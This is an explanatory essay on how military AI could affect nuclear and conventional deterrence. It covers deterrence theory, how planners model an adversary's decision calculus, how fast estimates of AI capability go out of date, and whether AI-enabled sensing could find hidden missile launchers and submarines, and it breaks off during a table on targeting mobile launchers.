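# Artificial intelligence and deterrence: how AI could change nuclear and conventional deterrence, and what follows from misreading an adversary's AI

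## What deterrence depends on and where AI enters

Deterrence is the practice of persuading an adversary not to do something, most often not to attack, by leading it to expect that the action would fail or bring it more harm than benefit. States practised it long before nuclear weapons existed. The theory dates mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, when American strategists tried to work out how two countries that could each destroy the other might both refrain from attacking. Later scholars extended the theory to wars without nuclear weapons.

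Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI), or plan to use it, to find the other side's forces, choose a response, guide weapons and break into computer networks. These uses affect deterrence because they shape an adversary's expectations. An adversary's opinion of these systems can change what it decides, even if they never perform as it expects.

### Threats and assurances

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make it act, for instance by withdrawing. In his example, a driver who parks across a road deters, because the other driver decides whether to crash. A driver who wants a parked car to move must drive at it so fast that only the person in the parked car can still prevent a collision.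 Compellence therefore needs a deadline and a definition of how much compliance is enough, while a deterrent threat can stay in place indefinitely. Warning a rival never to use a new weapon is deterrence, while demanding that it dismantle one it already operates is compellence, which is usually harder to enforce.

Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, through measures such as air defences or troops near the border. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation whether or not the attack succeeds. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* summarises how Snyder, a political scientist, compared the two in 1959. Adversaries tend to doubt punishment more than denial, since a defender may shrink from starting an enormously destructive exchange. But the damage they risk from punishment is much larger and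 harder to estimate. Few real strategies are purely one or the other, according to *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018). For example, a garrison on an ally's border resists an invasion, but an invader is also likely to kill its soldiers and so draw their home country into a larger war.

Mazarr and colleagues also distinguish general from immediate deterrence. General deterrence is the everyday effort to keep a rival from seriously considering an attack. Immediate deterrence is the attempt to stop a particular attack the rival is already preparing. It is harder because by then the rival has urgent reasons to act and would suffer for backing down.

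Deterrence requires that the defender have the capability to do what it threatens. The threat must also be credible, so that the adversary believes the defender would carry it out. Credibility is a particular problem when the defender has promised to protect a distant ally rather than itself. The threat must be communicated clearly enough that the adversary knows which act will bring the response. People more often forget that deterrence also requires assurance. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but gives him no choice, so "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that standing still will keep him safe.

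### A condition for attack

These pieces fit into one inequality. An adversary attacks if

p·B − (1 − p)·L − r·C > S

The left side is what the adversary expects an attack to be worth, and the right side is what it expects from holding back.

| Symbol | The adversary's estimate of | How a defender can change it |
|---|---|---|
| p | its chance of success | Denial: stronger defences, hidden or dispersed forces |
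| B | the gain from success | Seldom possible, short of ruining the prize |
| L | the cost of trying and failing | Defences that destroy more of the attacking force |
| r | the chance that the defender carries out the punishment | Firm commitments, retaliatory forces that survive attack |
| C | the cost of that punishment | Larger retaliatory forces, or a better choice of targets |
| S | the value of not attacking | Assurance: restraint, concessions, a tolerable peace |

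To take invented numbers, suppose the adversary values a successful attack at 100, expects to lose 60 if it fails, and puts its chance of success, p, at 0.7. It puts the punishment at 100 and its chance of suffering it, r, at 0.2. An attack is then worth 70 − 18 − 20 = 32, and if the value of holding back, S, is only 10, the adversary attacks. Any one of three changes would prevent this. Denial that cuts p to 0.5 lowers the value of attacking to 0, and a more credible threat that raises r to 0.5 lowers it to 2. Assurance that raises S to 35 leaves the attack worth 32 but makes holding back worth more.

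This structure is standard. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes deterrence as pushing the expected value of defiance below the expected value of compliance. Some versions leave out S. The political scientist Alexander George's formula, which Yamashita reproduces, weighs the likely costs of retaliation against the likely benefit of attacking and has no term for the alternative. That seems a real loss, because S can be very low, as it was for Soviet leaders when they invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Mazarr and colleagues observe that these leaders invaded mainly because they feared what would happen if they did nothing, and that they played down the risks of invading.

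S can also fall because of the defender's own threats. For the adversary that values attacking at 0 and waiting at 10, the value of waiting might drop to −40 if it comes to believe that the defender will strike soon in any case. The attack it had ruled out then becomes the better of two bad options. Schelling warned of this. Because the decision depends on what the adversary believes, every symbol in the table stands for the adversary's estimate, and a defender that is strong, resolute and peaceful can still fail to deter an adversary that believes otherwise.

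The inequality describes someone who adds up losses and gains, which governments do only roughly. Mazarr and colleagues cite Japan in 1941, whose leaders went to war despite powerful evidence of the risks, and they note that such decisions tend to form over months or years, often without anyone weighing everything at once. They also report the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow's argument that leaders with strong internal motives, such as political trouble at home, can become insensitive to threats. Paul Huth partly disagreed, because in the crises he examined most challengers had strategic aims, and short-term military and diplomatic moves did affect the outcome. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, names four biases that would distort the calculation: overconfidence, the planning fallacy (expecting a plan to take less time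 and money than such plans usually do), the illusion of validity (trusting a judgement because the evidence seems to fit together) and the prominence effect (letting the most salient consideration settle the matter). Overconfidence inflates p. The prominence effect is a bigger problem for the model, because a leader who decides that way is hardly adding anything up. McDermott is concerned with the leaders of new nuclear powers, many of whom face few institutional checks. The inequality is therefore more useful for seeing which belief a weapon or policy affects than for predicting whether a war will start.

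### Nuclear and conventional deterrence

Conventional deterrence, which relies on non-nuclear forces, depends mostly on p and L. Mazarr and colleagues quote John Mearsheimer's finding that it tends to fail when the attacker sees a way to win quickly and tends to hold when the attacker faces a long war of attrition. A quick victory means a high p and modest losses. A war of attrition brings heavy losses, and its outcome is hard to foresee.

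Nuclear deterrence depends mostly on r·C. Because C is so large, even a tiny r can deter. In the invented example, raising C from 100 to 10,000 would deter the adversary at any chance of retaliation above about 0.4 percent. But a threat to do so much damage is hard to believe when the stakes are small, because carrying it out would invite retaliation in kind. One result is what strategists call the stability-instability paradox, in which two nuclear powers that feel safe from all-out war may feel freer to fight or provoke each other at lower levels. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on a "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run more risk.

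All this presumes that the victim of a nuclear attack could still answer it. Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, and Wohlstetter (1959), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that many of his contemporaries wrongly took it for granted. One commentator had written that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that each bomber, even in a strong shelter, would have about one chance in a million of surviving the attack. He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force:

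- operate safely and affordably in peacetime
- survive the enemy's attack
- make and communicate the decision to retaliate
- reach enemy territory
- get through the enemy's active defences
- destroy the targets despite shelters and evacuation

An attacker can try to raise several of these hurdles. Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's co-author and a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying the whole arsenal, by disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or by building missile defences good enough to stop what remained. Destroying the arsenal would take counterforce attacks, which target an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. The inequality is a simplification here because it treats p and r as separate. In a nuclear first strike they are linked, since an attack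 that destroys the victim's weapons also removes most of the punishment.

When neither side has such an option, the result is strategic stability, in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines it as the absence of any rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) adds that wars can still happen under strategic stability, but not because a state was afraid to wait. A state that thinks its weapons have become easy to find may conclude that waiting is dangerous, which lowers its S, and its preparations may then alarm its rival.

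### A general-purpose technology

Horowitz uses "artificial intelligence" to mean machines performing tasks that people once believed required human intelligence. Most current systems rely on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data instead of following rules written by a programmer. These systems range from programs that recognise vehicles in photographs to large language models that write text and computer code.

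AI is a technology with many military uses, not a single weapon like a missile. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compared it to the combustion engine and electricity, which changed many of the things armies do. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) objected to talk of an "AI arms race" partly for this reason. AI therefore has no single effect on deterrence, as Lonergan (2025) concludes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Lonergan groups current and near-term military uses under four headings, which affect different terms of the inequality.

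Intelligence analysis mainly changes p and r. Software that sifts satellite images, intercepted signals and drone video might help an attacker find mobile launchers, the vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles and survive by moving and hiding. An attacker that trusted such software would raise its estimate of success and lower its estimate of retaliation. A defender can use the same tools to watch a border and spot an invasion force early, which lowers p for an attacker counting on surprise. Better knowledge of what a rival values could also raise C by helping planners tailor their threats accordingly.

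Decision-support software summarises reports, compares possible responses and sometimes recommends one. Faster decisions make it harder for an attacker to win before the defender reacts, so p falls. They also make punishment harder to forestall, so r rises. According to Lonergan, however, speed can weaken assurance. If the adversary suspects that machines could start a punishment too quickly for anyone to stop it, good behaviour no longer guarantees safety, and S falls. Even uncertainty about whether humans can stop the machines may be enough to lower S.

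AI inside weapons lets drones manoeuvre past countermeasures and close in on a target with little human control. Both attackers and defenders can use such drones, so p could rise or fall. L may fall, because an attacker that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer people if the attack fails. Armed forces could also build AI into nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. This would mainly affect r, because the system determines whether an order to retaliate gets through. It would also affect S if rivals fear an order that no human meant to give.

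The last use of AI is in cyber operations. AI can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them, and it can help defenders find and fix the same flaws first. An intruder who could disable a rival's command network would lower r, and one who could shut down a rival's power grid would have a new means of punishment with which to raise C.

None of the four affects B, the prize, very much. AI may also affect every term indirectly and more slowly, through the economy. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, treats the resources behind national power as a separate route by which AI affects security. A richer state can buy more of everything in the table's right-hand column.

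### Sophistication and method of employment

How far an adversary's AI changes these terms depends on its sophistication and its method of employment. Sophistication is how capable and reliable a system is at its task under military conditions, including jamming, bad weather and enemy deception. Method of employment is the task an armed force gives the system, and the authority, data, weapons and doctrine it is combined with. Experts who agree about a system's sophistication can still disagree about its employment. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, whose work Lonergan cites, expect AI to help armed forces most with organisation, planning and logistics, and do not expect it to replace human judgement in the confusion of battle.

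Suppose two armies buy the same image-recognition model, and it identifies armoured vehicles in drone video equally well for both. One army gives it to analysts at headquarters, who check its detections overnight and send a report to the front in the morning, after the tanks have moved. The other connects it to the drones above the front and to its artillery, trains its crews to use the output, and allows battery commanders to fire within two minutes of an alert. An attacker whose plan depended on moving tanks by road should put p far lower against the second army, perhaps even if that army's model were somewhat worse. But in a crisis the second army could shell a civilian convoy, or a patrol that had strayed over the border, before any officer had looked carefully at the picture. A neighbour that knows this has less reason to think that holding back will keep it safe.

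## How planners use intelligence about an adversary

A defender's planners have to infer the estimates in the inequality from what the adversary says, does and builds. The *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006) is one detailed public account of how they do this. U.S. Strategic Command, the headquarters that runs American nuclear forces, wrote it to guide planners through 2025.

The concept centres on the adversary's decision calculus, meaning how its leaders see the benefits of acting, the costs of acting and the consequences of restraint. These correspond roughly to p·B, (1 − p)·L + r·C, and S in the inequality. Strategic Command also considers the adversary's attitude to risk, which the inequality leaves out. A small chance of disaster may deter a cautious leader, while a leader more willing to take risks may give it little weight if the possible gain is large enough.

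### From intelligence to a plan

Planners begin by specifying which adversary they want to deter, from what action, and under what conditions. The conditions matter because the same leader may reason differently about using chemical weapons at the start of a war and using nuclear weapons near the end of a war he is losing. The adversary is seldom one person. A president may order an attack that a general has to carry out, and Strategic Command suggests promising such commanders good treatment after the war if they hold back.

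Analysts then study these people. A checklist in the National Institute for Public Policy's *A Deterrence Framework* (2022) covers how rational and predictable they have been, what motivates them, how determined they are, how they see the world, and how well they understand the United States. The last item matters because a leader who pays little attention to Washington may miss a warning.

Analysts use these profiles to estimate what the leaders hope to gain, what they fear losing, and what they expect to happen if they wait. They also need to know which forces the adversary would attack with, so that the defender can prepare to defeat them, and which assets its leaders prize, so that the defender knows what to threaten. Strategic Command asks analysts to mark what they do not know. When analysts disagree about something important, they should work out the consequences of each view.

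Planners next choose which of the adversary's beliefs to change. In a limited war, for example, it might be most useful to convince a leader that the United States will overthrow him if he escalates and will leave him in power if he does not. After choosing the belief, planners pick the deployments, exercises, statements or strikes that might produce it. They check how these actions would affect other countries' calculations, carry them out, and use the response to update the estimate. They also have to consider what the adversary can see in wartime, because a leader who is hiding from air strikes may never receive a message meant to reassure him.

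The concept's main example is the American effort to deter Saddam Hussein from using chemical weapons in 1991, when a coalition was about to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Saddam may have hoped they would slow the coalition's advance, kill many of its soldiers and frighten some members into leaving. The United States deployed defences against Iraq's Scud missiles, which made those gains less likely. President George H. W. Bush warned in a letter that Americans would "demand the strongest possible response", which many observers took as a nuclear threat. Washington also made clear that it wanted only to liberate Kuwait, so Saddam had some reason to think he would survive the war if he held back. In the inequality, the defences lowered p, the letter raised C, and the limited war aim raised S.

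Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, but this doesn't show which of the three measures mattered, or whether any of them did. Strategic Command concedes that when deterrence succeeds, usually nothing visible happens. It advises planners to ask whether a measure moves the adversary's calculations toward restraint, rather than predict whether deterrence will hold, because no one can locate the point at which an adversary would decide to attack. That seems sensible, though it leaves planners relying on indirect signs, which can be ambiguous. For example, a leader might send chemical shells back to a depot out of fear of retaliation, or because the trucks were needed elsewhere.

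AI makes one of the method's assumptions less reliable. Strategic Command assumed that the actions it wanted to deter would follow from deliberate decisions, and it set aside automatic responses and accidents. If an adversary allows software to open fire on its own, planners cannot use even a perfect profile of its leaders to predict when that will happen.

### Tailored deterrence and mirror-imaging

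Tailored deterrence means fitting threats and assurances to a particular adversary in particular circumstances. In *A Colloquy on “Tailoring” Nuclear Deterrence*, Ford and Payne (2026) discuss how far governments can do this. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, starts from the division of American strategists into two groups by Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official. One group, in which Payne puts Schelling, held that nuclear weapons are so terrible that any rational leader will react to them in much the same way. The other, which includes Wohlstetter, thought that leaders differ too much in temperament, beliefs and circumstances for one threat to work on all of them.

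Planners tailor deterrence partly to guard against mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons as they do. In the earlier example, an attack is worth 52 to the adversary before any punishment, and waiting is worth 10. Suppose planners threaten to wreck its economy, which they would count as a loss of 100, and make the threat believable enough that r reaches 0.5. They calculate that the attack is now worth only 2, so the adversary should hold back. But if its leader cares mostly about staying in power and counts a ruined economy as a loss of only 30, the attack is still worth 37, more than waiting.

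The Carter administration tried to avoid this mistake. According to *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring* (Payne, 2026), the administration concluded that Soviet leaders valued their political control and military assets most, and that the United States should be able to threaten both.

Mirror-imaging can also distort how planners frame a deterrent threat. Strategic Command observed that Americans came out of the Cold War believing that an adversary who is unsure how the United States will respond is easier to deter. Uncertainty may deter cautious adversaries, but a risk-taker can see it as an opportunity. Strategic Command's remedy is to make analysts write down their assumptions and reasoning so they can test both against what the adversary later does.

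A more recent case involves AI directly. According to *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026), many analysts throughout the 2010s dismissed Chinese leaders' calls for self-reliance in semiconductors and AI, assuming that China would be unwilling or unable to bear the costs. But China accepted "good-enough" production standards and went on to make fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips at home. At least part of the error looks like mirror-imaging, because the analysts misjudged which sacrifices Chinese leaders would find worthwhile.

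Ford supports tailoring but thinks it has limits. Nobody can know an adversary's whole leadership in the detail that ideal tailoring requires. Leaders and circumstances change faster than nuclear forces can, and a country with several adversaries has only one arsenal. He would therefore tailor doctrine, statements and signals, and keep a larger and more flexible arsenal than any single estimate of an adversary would require. Ford also knows of no case in which the United States worked out what an adversary most feared losing, changed its forces to threaten that, and told the adversary so. Payne, by contrast, finds tailoring in American nuclear planning from the 1970s.

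Payne also points out that strategic deterrence has not failed catastrophically since the United States adopted tailoring. This is weak evidence, since deterrence did not fail catastrophically under earlier policies either, and Payne grants that nobody knows whether tailoring is the reason. His better argument is that studying an opponent can reveal that no threat will work. His extreme example is Hitler in his bunker in 1945, whose decisions seemed intended to help destroy German society. A government that recognises such an opponent in time can put its effort into defence.

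Both men favour a larger and more varied American arsenal than believers in minimum deterrence would want. Such an arsenal could also lower a rival's S. In a footnote to the 2006 concept, Strategic Command warned that forces able to disarm an adversary might make its leaders feel they must use their weapons or lose them.

### What current doctrine keeps and changes

Planners continue to use the 2006 method. *Who will we—and they—be on Day 30 or Day 1000* (Wright, 2025), a report for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, describes Strategic Command as still assessing how adversaries see the costs and benefits of acting and of restraint. In 2025 its commander, General Anthony J. Cotton, promised senators tailored strategies based on the best understanding of adversaries' decision-making and perceptions (*Testimony of General Anthony J. Cotton*). U.S. Strategic Command's *Mission Statement* (2026) lists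 adversary perceptions among the things planners consider when developing options for the president, along with operations already under way and the availability of forces.

Planners now worry more about facing several adversaries at once. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy treats this "simultaneity" as a central problem. Simultaneity makes it harder to tailor deterrence to each adversary, since a deployment that frightens one may reassure or provoke another. Wright wants planners to estimate how leaders on both sides will think on day 30 or day 1000 of a confrontation, which may last for years, because an assessment of an adversary's calculus describes only one moment.

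American nuclear policy may also be changing. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) reports that the Pentagon chose to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal Nuclear Posture Review, which it last completed in 2022. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the official in charge, announced a fresh look at the guidance for using nuclear weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2026), he had no change to announce yet and said the public would not see the review. The Arms Control Association also cites an NBC report that Colby wants to put less emphasis on damage limitation, the effort to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible before it can use them. Damage limitation depends far more on knowing where weapons are than on knowing what leaders think. If the United States relied on it less, understanding enemy leaders would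 presumably matter more.

British doctrine separates nuclear and conventional planning more firmly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 1/19* (2019) keeps the two apart in control and classification, but calls for nuclear experts to join military planning from the start whenever the adversary has nuclear weapons.

### Reading capability and intention

Planners need estimates of both an adversary's capability, which is what it could do, and its intentions, which are what it wants or plans to do. A state can have the ships for an invasion but no wish to invade, or the reverse. The people who make these estimates tend to rely on different evidence for each.

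*In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to examine how Britain assessed Nazi Germany before the Second World War, and how the United States assessed the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. It concludes that leaders give great weight to vivid information, such as their impressions of a foreign leader they have met, while intelligence services give more weight to the adversary's weapons, which they have long experience in counting. Neither habit suits AI very well, because leaders can't assess software through personal meetings and it gives intelligence services little to count.

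People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Yarhi-Milo quotes Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied misperception, as saying that this happens even with costly actions because observers disagree about what the behaviour is correlated with. An official who believes that governments start wars to distract their citizens will treat riots in a rival's capital as a warning, while a colleague who rejects that theory will not. Prior suspicion has a similar effect. Officials who already think a rival is hostile may explain its withdrawal of troops as a trick or the result of a shortage of money. Yarhi-Milo did not examine whose assessments were correct, so her study does not show whether planners should trust the leader or the intelligence service.

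Bick and Potter want analysts to pay more attention to what foreign leaders say in public, at least about their long-term aims. Vladimir Putin and other Russian officials had described for years what they would do to stop Ukraine moving towards the West. In autumn 2021, American intelligence foresaw the full-scale invasion, but only after it obtained specific information about Moscow's plans. Statements about timing are much less reliable. Bick and Potter note that, days before he invaded, Putin told the German chancellor he would pull back troops. However, their argument relies heavily on threats that came true. To judge how seriously to take a threatening speech, analysts would also have to count the speeches that led to nothing.

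### How fast estimates age

In a crisis, estimates of an adversary's intentions usually go out of date faster than estimates of its capabilities, because a leader can decide overnight to attack or call off an attack while the army stays much the same. In peacetime the reverse can be true, since a government's long-term aims may last for decades while AI can improve a great deal within a year.

War changes what people want and what they will endure. Wright points out that air force leaders on both sides of the Second World War repeatedly underestimated how well civilians would adapt to bombing. A planner who makes the same mistake will overestimate C.

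An estimate of a steadily improving technology becomes too low as it ages. If a capability doubles every D months, an estimate that was right when analysts made it is too low by a factor of 2^(L/D) after L months.

| Doubling time (D) | Estimate 6 months old | 12 months old | 18 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times too low | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 64 |

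Analysts can correct an old estimate by extrapolating, but they need to know the doubling time, D. If an estimate is 18 months old and they assume a doubling time of six months when the true figure is three, they will multiply by 8 instead of 64, and the result will still be eight times too low. If progress had stopped when the estimate was made, the same correction would make it eight times too high.

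Small errors in estimating an adversary's AI capabilities matter more when rivals are nearly equal. If one country's systems are ten times better, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two still shows who is ahead, but it may not when the gap is small. Bick and Potter give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose performance surprised the United States when the gap between the two countries was already narrowing.

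These factors apply to a laboratory score, and military capability generally changes more slowly. An army has to connect a new model to its sensors and radios, test it against jamming, train crews and buy equipment. Suppose an artillery unit needs 20 minutes from when a drone films a tank to when the unit fires its first shell. Identifying the tank takes 8 minutes, and getting approval, passing on the coordinates and aiming take the other 12. Software that identifies tanks eight times faster cuts the total to 13 minutes, and software that is 64 times faster cuts it to just over 12. An observer who misjudged the software's speed by a factor of 64 would therefore misjudge the unit's speed by a factor of about 1.6.

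Delays in fielding also give observers some warning. If an army always takes two years to put a new model into service, its equipment improves at the same rate as the laboratory's models but stays two years behind. The army would then still be six months from using a model that the laboratory demonstrated 18 months ago.

Nuclear forces change more slowly still. Ford writes that the two production lines the United States has planned for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads, will together make 80 a year, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 a year at the Cold War peak. At that rate, 1,000 new pits would take more than 12 years, so an estimate of how quickly the United States could expand its arsenal should stay roughly right for a long time.

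Cyber operations are the main exception, because the weapon is mostly software. An army that already has suitable drones might also improve them quickly with a software update. Analysts would therefore do better to date each part of an estimate separately, and to review their estimates of software more often than those of missiles.

### When more intelligence does harm

Planners may not always benefit from collecting as much intelligence as they can and updating constantly. In decision theory, information that takes no resources to collect cannot, on average, leave an ideal decision-maker worse off, because she can always ignore it. But this result assumes that she knows how reliable the information is and that nobody changes their behaviour because she is watching. An adversary can make both assumptions false.

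Suppose analysts think there is a 20 percent chance that a rival's new targeting software works. They expect a public demonstration to succeed 80 percent of the time if the software works and 20 percent of the time if it does not. After one successful demonstration they should raise their estimate to 50 percent, and after a second, independent one to 80 percent. Now suppose the rival stages its demonstrations, so that they succeed just as often whether or not the software works. The estimate should then stay at 20 percent, because the demonstrations provide no information about whether the software works. Analysts who don't suspect the staging will wrongly become more confident in the software with each reported success.

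Accurate information can mislead too, if there is a lot of it and most of it is irrelevant. Officials who already have a theory about the rival will find something in it to support that theory, and may then feel better informed than they are.

Revising threats frequently can also weaken them. A government might warn in March that it will retaliate for any cyberattack on its power grid. In May, after new intelligence suggests that the rival fears escalation, it might limit the warning to attacks that kill people, then widen it again in July. Even if each version fits the latest estimate, the rival may decide that the government does not know what it would fight for, which lowers r, or that almost anything could provoke it, which lowers S. The rival will probably adjust its policy in response. Ford says that such mutual adjustment can calm a rivalry or make it more volatile, and that adding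 a third country makes the outcome harder to predict.

Still, Strategic Command has good reason to warn against a fixed plan, since an adversary's calculations change. Planners can reasonably compromise by revising private estimates whenever the evidence justifies it, but changing public threats only when doing so might affect the adversary's choice. In the running example, attacking is worth 2 to the adversary and waiting is worth 10. A report that raises the estimated value of attacking to 4 does not justify a new public warning, but one that raises it to 9 probably does, because nobody can measure these values to within a point.

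## Whether AI could expose hidden nuclear forces

An attacker who wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to know, almost without error, where the rival's weapons were at the moment of the strike. Nuclear powers keep their second-strike capability largely by denying each other that knowledge. The argument that AI could supply it has four premises:

- Retaliation depends on concealment.
- AI greatly improves the detection of hidden launchers and submarines.
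- An attacker can turn detections into the destruction of nearly every weapon at nearly the same time.
- The defender cannot adapt before the attacker is ready.

If any of the four is false, the rival can probably still retaliate.

The current debate goes back to *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), in which the political scientists Lieber and Press argued that states were losing their two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons. More accurate missiles threatened weapons in hardened silos, and better remote sensing threatened hidden weapons. They wanted the United States to improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. Snyder and Pelopidas replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to doubt the survival of American missile submarines. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank,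 has since made an argument about AI similar to Lieber and Press's, though even he observes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that they did not examine the underwater technologies in depth.

### How launchers and submarines hide

A mobile launcher is a large truck that is easy to see from the roadside, but it survives because an attacker cannot watch every road at once. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani described crews hiding under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, then driving in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud. Crews can also move between satellite passes. Many Russian and Chinese patrol routes run through mountains, which, as Pimpale points out, block a radar satellite's slanting view of the road.

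A ballistic missile submarine has far more space to hide in. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so searchers mostly listen. Only low-frequency sound travels far enough to be useful, and the ocean distorts it and adds its own noise. Winter-Levy says modern nuclear submarines are so hard for one another to detect that they sometimes collide. American missile submarines spread out across the deep Atlantic and Pacific, while Russia and China tend to keep theirs in "bastions", coastal waters that their navies can guard.

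This kind of concealment has failed before. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to bring their missiles within range of the United States. Pimpale describes how the US Navy laid listening devices there, then sent submarines and aircraft to narrow down the position of each submarine detected. The man who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s said his staff could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". In Winter-Levy's view, the advantage never became large enough for a disarming strike, and it did not last. By 2018, a retired senior naval intelligence officer doubted that the United States could reliably find even China's relatively noisy missile submarines in a crisis.

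Concealment protects mobile launchers and missile submarines only while they are deployed. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons whose locations are known, and most navies have only some of their missile submarines at sea. An attacker who achieved complete surprise would need to find a handful of submarines and could hit almost everything else at known locations. Pimpale considers this the most feasible kind of first strike, and it depends least on AI. The obvious precaution is to send out more launchers and submarines earlier, but this wears out crews and equipment and may alarm the other side.

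### How AI would combine sensor data

Satellite pictures have become much cheaper. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) compare the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s with the SkySats that the company Planet operates today. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and could show details about 10 metres across. A SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and can show details half a metre across. Two SPOTs could photograph a given place once a day. The 21 SkySats average six times a day, and Planet plans to reach 30.

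People cannot look at all these pictures, and Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more data than its analysts can digest. Engineers could train software to recognise launchers from existing images, including some from public parades in Beijing. A radar satellite, which works at night and through cloud, might first detect a truck-sized object near a missile base. The Cipher Brief describes radar detection as a common first step in current intelligence work. An optical satellite could then take a closer look, while intercepted radio signals might show whether a missile unit had left its base. The software would combine these clues to estimate the probability that the object is a launcher, and use that estimate to select where to look next.

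A hypothetical example shows why combining sensors helps so much. Suppose 100 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 ordinary trucks of similar size, and each sensor recognises 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the trucks for launchers.

| Rule for reporting a launcher | Launchers found, on average | Trucks wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor detects it | 99 | 1,000 |
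| Both of two sensors detect it | 98 | 10 |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | 99.97 | 30 |

With one sensor, about ten out of every eleven reports are wrong. With three, the attacker finds every launcher about 97 percent of the time and has only 30 false targets. These figures strongly favor the attacker, but they depend on the sensors making their mistakes independently. A defender will try to make them fail together. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and a layer of opaque fabric on the mesh blocks cameras too, which leaves the attacker with one sensor out of three.

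At sea, software would combine sonar with magnetic detectors, satellite radar used to find wakes, and lasers. Pimpale concedes that none of these would be enough alone. Lasers can detect submarines down to about 200 metres but do not work through cloud. A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector must be eight times as sensitive to double its range.

A detector's range determines how many the searcher needs. Suppose underwater drones travelling at 10 kilometres an hour have to sweep 10 million square kilometres of ocean once a day. This would take about 3,500 drones with magnetic detectors that reach 6 kilometres, a range Pimpale says China achieved in 2017, and about 70,000 with ordinary detectors that reach 300 metres. A submarine that a drone detected one morning could still be 200 kilometres away by the next unless something followed it.

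Horowitz doubts that drones can track submarines. They would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods, but they have little room for batteries, and water makes it hard for them to report what they find. He thinks current batteries and electronics can't support enough sensors even to watch the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use. AI could make drones better at following a submarine without instructions, but it would help less with power and communications. Pimpale suggests that small nuclear reactors might solve the power problem. The claim that AI improves detection is therefore fairly well founded for launchers, but for submarines it depends on several other technologies also improving.

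### From detection to destruction

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) calls the steps in attacking a mobile launcher a "value chain". After recognising a launcher, the attacker has to keep track of it, pass its location to a commander, get approval to fire, send the target data to a weapon, and deliver the weapon before the launcher has moved too far. The attacker then has to check the result and perhaps fire again. It must do all this for every launcher at about the same time, while also attacking submarines, silos and bomber bases.

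Horowitz stresses that an attacker needs more than a launcher's location at one moment, because the launcher will move while the attacker communicates and fires. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour in a direction the attacker does not know, and one nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres.

| Delay between last sighting and impact | Distance the launcher could cover | Area it could be in | Warheads needed to cover the area |
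|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 13 km | 560 km² | 20 |
| 30 minutes | 20 km | 1,260 km² | 45 |
| 60 minutes | 40 km | 5,030 km² | 178 |

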